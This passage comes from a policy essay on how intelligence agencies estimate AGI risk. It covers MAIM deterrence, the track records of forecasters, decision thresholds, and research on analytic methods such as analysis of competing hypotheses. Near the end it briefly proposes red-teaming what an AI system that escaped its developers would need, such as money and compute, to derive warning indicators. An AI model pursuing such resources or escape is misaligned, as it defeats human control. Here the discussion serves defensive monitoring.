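Secrecy would also affect China's estimates. If American models stopped appearing in public, Chinese analysts would have to guess what the project had achieved, and might well guess too high. Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when each state is unsure what the others can do. She prefers faster development that rivals can observe, whereas Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger. They disagree less about secrecy, since Brundage wants governments to adopt safety standards that others can verify.

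Governments could reduce the conflict between security and criticism by deciding separately whether to keep each kind of information secret. Critics mainly need to know how a model performed in safety tests and what has gone wrong, while thieves want the model and the method for training it. Some test results would help a rival, as Anthropic said of METR's evidence, but a record of accidents would usually help a rival much less than a copy of the model would.

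### A strategy that depends on knowing a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence in which an estimate of a rival's AI project could lead to an attack. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, they argue, none will make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

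Nuclear deterrence requires much less intelligence about a rival's plans than MAIM does. A state knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, and its promise to retaliate does not depend on predicting what the enemy will invent. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the rival succeeds, so it must judge which project is a bid for dominance and how close it is. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise part of this difficulty. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical problem, and surveillance of rival AI projects as a "wicked" one, with no clear boundaries or test of success.

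Even good surveillance would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose rivals run 100 large AI projects, five of which are bids for dominance, and analysts flag 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 10 per cent of the rest. On average, they would flag 4.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 harmless ones. If every flagged project were sabotaged, about two in three acts of sabotage would hit a harmless project. The numbers are invented, but false alarms would remain common unless analysts very rarely flagged harmless projects.

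*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. In their edited collection, Kreps and Brundage draw a related warning from the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller. Leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so fear of a decisive weapon could lead to a preventive attack even if the weapon is technically impossible.

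*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes safeguards including openness about data centres, clear steps of escalation, and building AI facilities far from cities. Openness would help most, because analysts would have to guess less. Covert interference with a training run would also do less harm than a missile strike if the intelligence behind it were wrong. But a state that believed its rival was cheating would discount whatever the rival let it see, much as American analysts discounted the UN inspectors who found nothing in Iraq.

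### How other judges compare

Limited trust in the agencies would matter less if someone else were clearly more reliable. How far to trust a judge depends on what they gain from a particular answer, what evidence they can see, and how accurate their past forecasts have been.

| Judge | Incentive | Access | Record on AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | To attract investors and avoid regulation | Their own unreleased models | Slightly too fast since early 2025 |
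| Academic and other AI researchers | Reputation and research funding | Mostly published work | Too slow |
| Superforecasters | Accurate scores | Public information | Slower still |
| Specialist AI forecasters | Accurate scores, though some campaign for a pause | Mostly public information | Fairly close, with large revisions in 2026 |
| Intelligence agencies | To serve a president who has an AI policy | Secrets about rivals | No published forecasts of AGI |

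Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd has argued since 2025 that AGI may come by 2030, so the conclusion suits his own view, but most of the figures are public. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

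Company leaders' predictions were closer. Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to arrive in six to 18. This doesn't make them good judges of risk, because they have expected rapid progress throughout and happened to be speaking during a period of it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that "wild expectations" have been common in AI since the field began.

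AI companies' own safety assessments have done less well under review. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, the company thought its estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. The difference is small, but the public version left out a qualification, as happened with the Iraq estimate.

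The most closely watched specialists are the AI Futures Project, a small group whose scenario of rapid progress, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), treated 2027 as the likeliest single year for AGI. Its members publish their revisions, which is unusual, and they revised a good deal in 2026:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By July they thought 75 per cent was nearer the mark.
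- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for full automation of software engineering at a leading AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed their dates only slightly and felt "somewhat more confident" in them.
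- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that an AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

The forecasters had become more confident three months before their largest revision of the year. Under their most aggressive August model, the speed-up they later inferred from METR's findings had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening. Anyone can see this because they published the number. If an intelligence agency made the same mistake in a classified estimate, the public would probably not find out for decades.

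The group calls the METR report the biggest influence on its November forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many others who moved their forecast dates earlier in response to it. By 19 November, defence officials could read in Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. An official who treated every revised forecast as separate confirmation would count the same evidence more than once, much as analysts did with reports from Curveball. METR is a far better source than Curveball was, because it published its range of uncertainty and disclosed the redactions. Mowshowitz also points out that the finding agrees with what the companies have reported about themselves. He still thinks some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

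These records show who has been good at predicting test scores, revenue and dates, but none concerns the danger from AGI. Someone can be right about all of those and wrong about whether people will keep control of AGI. Agreement between judges with different incentives and evidence is therefore more informative than any one judge's opinion, provided they did not all get their view from the same source.

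### How likely a threat must be before acting

Leaders can't wait for a trustworthy estimate if the threat may arrive first. How sure they need to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, M the harm from failing to act against a real threat, and F the harm from acting against one that is not real. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M).

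If a miss does fifty times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/51, or about 2 per cent. This assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If acting works only half the time, the threshold rises to 1/26, or about 4 per cent.

A threshold this low makes sense for cheap precautions, such as testing models, rehearsing an emergency or requiring companies to report incidents, but not for responses that could themselves do great harm. The costs below are invented to show how much the threshold changes.

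| Response to the threat | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, emergency plans, incident reports | 50 times | 2% |
| A long halt to training the most capable models | 10 times | 9% |
| Sabotage that might start a limited conflict | Twice | 33% |
| An attack that would probably start a major war | Equal | 50% |
| An attack that could lead to nuclear war | Half | 67% |

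A race is more complicated because it can cause a disaster of its own. Suppose losing a race to a rival would do 1 unit of harm and losing control of AI would do 5, and that racing would guarantee victory but add 5 percentage points to the chance of losing control. Racing would then add 0.25 units of expected harm (0.05 × 5), so it would be worthwhile only if the rival otherwise had more than a 25 per cent chance of winning. If racing added 10 points, that chance would have to be above 50 per cent. A leader who considered only the danger of falling behind would start racing on much weaker evidence.

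The agencies' official vocabulary is too coarse for the lowest of these thresholds. "Remote" covers probabilities from 1 to 5 per cent, so a president who read that a loss of control was remote would not know whether the probability was above or below 2 per cent.

Distrust of the agencies can also strengthen the case for cheap precautions while weakening the case for dangerous responses. Suppose the agencies put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 1 per cent, but a leader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that they have misfiled the evidence and that the true figure is 10 per cent. The leader's estimate should be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 per cent, which is enough to justify the cheap precautions. Now suppose the agencies report a 70 per cent chance that a rival is about to build a decisive AI weapon, but the leader thinks there is an even chance that the report rests on one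 bad source, in which case the true figure is only 20 per cent. The combined estimate is 45 per cent, which is too low to justify an attack that would probably start a major war.

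## Methods meant to prevent analytic failure, and whether they work

Leaders would have less reason to discount official estimates if the agencies could show that their methods work. After September 11 and Iraq, American agencies adopted written standards, step-by-step techniques for weighing evidence and new ways of encouraging dissent. Researchers have tested only some of these, and the best-known technique did poorly.

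### Written standards

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the terms analysts use for likelihood and nine standards for the quality of their work. The agencies first adopted it in 2007, and ODNI issued the current version in 2015. Several of the standards address mistakes analysts had made before.

| What analysts should do | Earlier mistake it addresses |
|---|---|
| Describe how good their sources are and which ones matter most | Relying on Curveball for the claim about mobile factories |
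| Separate information from assumptions, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong | Presuming that Iraq still had weapons |
| Assess plausible alternatives, especially unlikely events with large effects | Not examining whether the Soviet regime could fall |
| Explain when and why a judgement has changed | Moving from "could have" to "has" on Iraq's biological weapons |
| Tell readers about significant differences between agencies | Leaving Tenet unaware of the dispute over the tubes for over a year |

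If analysts had followed these rules in 2002, members of Congress would have learned how much depended on one man whom nobody had checked. The rules would probably have helped less before September 11, because they apply to reports that analysts write, and the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. An agency can likewise follow all the rules and still neglect AGI.

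Agencies grade a sample of their reports on a four-point scale for each of the standards, according to National Intelligence University (2024). Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, advised using at least three graders per report, because one person's grades are not reliable enough.

It is also unclear whether a report with good grades is more likely to be right. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* lists that link as one of three assumptions behind the directive, and the agencies can't check it because they don't systematically score their forecasts. Stastny and Lehner studied 41 American reports written five to seven years after the directive first took effect. The forecasts that readers drew from those reports were no more accurate than giving every event a 50 per cent chance. But nobody has scored similar reports from before 2007, so the directive may still have improved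 accuracy.

### Scoring evidence against rival explanations

The 2004 law that created the Director of National Intelligence also required agencies to use structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for reasoning through a problem. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. They rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and remove evidence that fits them all equally well. Then they add up only the negative ratings and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

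Heuer wanted to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The CIA treated Iraq's secrecy about the aluminium tubes as a sign that they were for centrifuges. An analyst filling in Heuer's grid might have noticed that Iraq was secretive about ordinary purchases too.

Counting only the negative ratings can rank a weakly supported explanation above a strongly supported one. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which four pieces of evidence strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it, so it scores −2. A rival explanation has almost no support and one piece of evidence mildly against it, so it scores −1 and ranks higher. The rule resembles Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Mandel and his co-authors argue that Popper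 had universal claims in mind, such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. A single contradictory fact seldom refutes a claim about a particular case, such as the claim that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) report the main controlled test in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. They studied 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the work. The organisation's trainers taught the method to a randomly chosen half, who then used it on a puzzle. The other half worked on the puzzle however they liked.

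The puzzle concerned a man from an invented region whose four tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. Analysts had 12 facts about him, such as his age and languages, and knew how common each was in each tribe. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he belonged to the Conda, the second-largest tribe.

| Result | With the method | Without it |
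|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 12% | 52% |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 4% | 44% |
| Reached the conclusion that their own working implied | 64% | 100% |
| Average error in their probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |

Guessing would have found the right tribe 25 per cent of the time. The two consistency figures for analysts without the method come from only nine and 16 people, because the others left no working that the researchers could check. The difference in average error could be due to chance.

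The method includes no step for base rates. Someone who ignored the tribes' sizes but handled the 12 facts perfectly would have given the smallest tribe, the Acanda, the best chance, at about 36 per cent. Its true chance was 8 per cent, the lowest of the four.

The method did help analysts recognise which facts were informative. Their ratings of the facts' usefulness correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others. But this did not make their final probabilities more accurate.

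Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the method's central rule of counting only evidence against each explanation. The experiment therefore tested how people use the method after half a day's training, which is what an agency needs to know before paying for that training. Defenders of the method could point out that the experiment did not test how well it works when people follow it exactly.

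The puzzle was also much tidier than real intelligence work. Dhami, Belton and Mandel see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem would succeed on a hard one. This doesn't quite follow, because the puzzle listed all four possible answers, and listing the possibilities was the step analysts most needed on Iraq. Filling in a grid might have prompted someone to suggest that Saddam had secretly disarmed. It would not have exposed Curveball, because analysts could have entered his reports on separate rows as if they came from different people.

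Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested the layout of the grid on 161 students and staff at a British university. The standard layout reduced confirmation bias no more than plain text did, but a grid with the explanations down the side did reduce it. In a second study, most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias in the first place. If that is typical, many analysts with no stake in the answer don't have the bias that the method is meant to correct. The Iraq analysts, by contrast, had held their view for years, as had most of their colleagues.

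Some weak evidence suggests that structured techniques broaden analysis. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that, in a small sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used them covered a wider range of possible outcomes. But this may be because analysts used them when they had more time or a more open question.

### Training, teams and averaging

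The IARPA forecasting tournament produced better evidence for simpler methods. The Good Judgment Project assigned many of its volunteers at random to work with or without training, and alone or in teams. The training covered topics such as base rates and common biases. In 2014 Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and two colleagues reported that training improved accuracy by about 10 per cent, and that working in teams or prediction markets improved it about as much. Better formulas for combining forecasts improved accuracy by about 35 per cent over a plain average. A 10 per cent gain would lower a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18, which is modest, but the training took less than an hour.

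Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tried something similar on the 50 British analysts. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent, but the total averaged 154 per cent without Heuer's method and 177 per cent with it. The researchers adjusted each set as little as possible to make it add up, for example by changing 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent to 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error by 35 per cent, and then averaging all 50 analysts' answers brought the total reduction to 61 per cent.

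Part of that gain came simply from pulling extreme figures towards the middle, since averaging random answers also reduced the error. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random answers did not do. Most of the improvement came from combining just two or three people's answers, so even a small office could use the method.

Averaging helps only when people make different mistakes. If 25 analysts are each wrong by about 20 points in random directions, their average will typically be wrong by about 4 (20 ÷ √25). If all 25 are 20 points too high because they share an assumption, the average will also be 20 points too high. During the missile gap, a shared assumption made every agency's forecast far too high, so no formula for combining them could have come close.

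*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that agencies add such forecasting methods to the structured techniques they already use. This is sensible for questions that resolve within months, where the tournament's evidence applies. For an unprecedented threat, the methods could still make analysts' probabilities consistent, but nobody could score those probabilities for accuracy.

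### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Devil's advocates and red teams are meant to challenge assumptions that everyone shares, though Betts warned that colleagues learn to discount compulsory objections.

Experiments partly support him. The management researchers Charles Schwenk and Richard Cosier generally found that people made better predictions after reading a devil's advocate's critique of an expert's advice than after reading the advice alone. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people came up with more and better ideas when a member of their group sincerely disagreed with them than when one played devil's advocate. This was true even when the devil's advocate privately held the view she was arguing for, so openly assigning the role seems to have weakened her influence. In a companion experiment, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think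 of more arguments for their original opinion.

These were short discussions of invented cases, and Nemeth's team measured people's thinking, not the accuracy of their predictions. Still, the results suggest that an agency gains more from protecting analysts who really disagree than from appointing a devil's advocate.

Israel has the longest experience with assigned dissent. After the 1973 war took the country by surprise, its military intelligence directorate set up a review unit to argue against agreed assessments. The army was again unprepared on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

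The army's own investigations, published in February 2025, found that officers had believed for years that Hamas did not want a full-scale war and that the border barrier would contain any raid. Military intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault, known in Israel as Jericho Wall, but considered it unrealistic. On the night before the attack, officers noticed unusual activity and settled on reassuring explanations for it.

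Shin Bet, the domestic security service, reported in March 2025 that it had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 without treating it as a real threat. It also blamed government policy, including the decision to let Qatari money into Gaza. Shin Bet and the army were each investigating themselves, and Shin Bet had an interest in sharing the blame. But their account of the central mistake embarrassed them, which makes it more credible. In November 2025 a panel appointed by the army's new chief and led by the retired general Sami Turgeman concluded that the army had had enough good information to give a warning.

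Sincere dissent also failed. The New York Times reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and that a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Israeli media also reported that the head of the review unit warned in September that Hamas might be heading for a conflict. If so, the unit did its job, but nobody with authority was required to act on its warning or explain why they didn't.

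This failure shows that an agency can have a permanent devil's advocate and still keep a false assumption for years. It doesn't prove that the review unit was useless, because outsiders can't tell how often the unit corrected other assessments. It might also help to require an officer who rejects a warning to write down what evidence would change their mind. The colonel would then have had to name something that Hamas was not yet doing, and analysts could have watched for it.

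### Written dissents, outside reviewers and job protection

The evidence on institutional safeguards consists almost entirely of individual cases. Written dissents have often been right, including those of the State Department analysts who doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and of John Helgerson on Gorbachev. But people remember the dissents that proved correct, and nobody has counted the others. A dissent also helps only those who read it, and according to The Washington Post, no more than six senators read past the summary of the Iraq estimate before voting on the war.

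Separating estimators from policymakers has similar support. The Iraq estimate's wording became more certain while its drafters were also preparing a public paper for the White House. But leaders may ignore analysts they rarely meet. Jay Clayton is both Director of National Intelligence and head of the White House's AI task force. Congress could preserve some separation by requiring the National Intelligence Council to send its AI estimates to the intelligence committees when it sends them to him.

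Outside review can fail if the reviewers all think alike. Some 40 advisers did not correct the missile estimates, and the choice of members largely settled what Team B would conclude. The experiments on averaging suggest it would be better for reviewers to write down their own probabilities before they see the agency's draft or talk to one another. Any wide disagreement would then be visible, and the agency would find it harder to claim that the reviewers agreed.

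Analysts who face political pressure can complain in confidence to an ombuds in ODNI, who can open an inquiry. Under the directive, analysts from other agencies must normally use their own agency's procedures first. The ombuds can make recommendations but cannot reverse a dismissal, and reports to a deputy of the Director, even though the Director may be the source of the pressure.

Congress could give senior analysts legal protection, but a similar law failed to protect inspectors general, who investigate misconduct in their departments. Presidents must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen without notice. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

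The House Intelligence Committee recognises political pressure as a problem in its 2026 review. It recalls that after the bombing of the USS Cole, CIA analysts stopped circulating written reports on who was responsible because they assumed the government did not want them. Yet none of the review's 20 recommendations would protect analysts from such pressure.

### Proposals for technological surprise and AI

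Langan Riekhof and Lin list remedies for technological surprise, and several of the committee's recommendations would serve the same purpose. None has had a controlled test in this setting, so the best available way to judge them is to ask what each would have changed in the past.

| Proposal | Failure it would address | Failure it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Scan papers, patents and business activity continuously | Officials' surprise at DeepSeek's R1 | Programmes kept out of print, such as Soviet biological weapons |
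| Have scientists act as a rival's red team | Assuming that weaker chips would hold China back | Doubts about what a rival's leaders will choose |
| Appoint a devil's advocate among policymakers | Inaction at home in the summer of 2001 | False intelligence that leaders already believe, as on Iraq |
| Review why leaders did not act on warnings | Repeated neglect, as with pandemics | Alarms that leaders acted on wrongly |
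| Compare analysts' successes with their mistakes | Learning only from famous failures | Threats with no past cases |
| Set up a reserve of former intelligence officers | The shortage of al Qaeda analysts in 2001 | Assumptions that the former officers share |
| Exchange more information with companies | Ignorance of what developers already know | Companies' control over what they disclose |

The case for scanning open sources is the clearest, because the evidence on DeepSeek was public and free. The committee wants this work to have its own budget lines, training standards and job category. It reports that 20 per cent of the President's Daily Brief already comes from such sources. Deciding which of millions of papers matter is harder, and Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest using AI for this and for generating scenarios. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*,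 also thought AI could track signs of coming conflict and quickly set out what might follow a shock. The main obstacles they saw were scarce data on rare events and the difficulty of modelling individual leaders' decisions. Faster software would not remove either. If every agency relied on the same few AI models, the agencies' errors might become more alike, which would weaken the case for averaging their views.

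The red team that Langan Riekhof and Lin propose would have to work within a rival's limits. Engineers limited to the chips that China could buy might have tried the software techniques that DeepSeek used. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that such exercises fail when participants do what they themselves would do instead of what the rival would do. Analysts made that mistake with India in 1998. A red team on AGI could also ask what a system that had escaped its developers would need, such as money and computing power, and turn the answers into indicators. The agencies skipped these steps before September 11.

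Langan Riekhof and Lin would place a devil's advocate among policymakers. This addresses a weakness in the Israeli arrangement, where the contrarians worked for intelligence and others decided whether to listen. One of their models is the "tenth man" in the film *World War Z*, who must argue the opposite when everyone else agrees. Nemeth's findings suggest that a real tenth man would be less effective. The advocate might do more good if they could require a written plan for the unwelcome possibility, since the plan would be useful even if nobody believed the advocate's argument.

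Reviews of ignored warnings would put some of the responsibility on leaders, who can now blame the agencies for almost any surprise. But hindsight makes an ignored warning look clearer than it was, so reviewers would also need to read warnings about events that never happened. The committee's proposal to study successes partly meets this need. The committee also wants reviewers to ask whether there was evidence against a theory, and whether analysts would have read the same reports differently if they had concerned another country. If analysts had asked the second question about the aluminium tubes, they might have noticed that at least fourteen other countries used the same alloy in rockets.

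The committee's recommendation on AI is narrower. It focuses on terrorists and others who might use AI to build weapons, and calls for rigorous testing and human oversight of the agencies' own AI tools. It would not correct the tendency to classify signs of lost control over AI as familiar threats, because it assigns no office to look for those signs.
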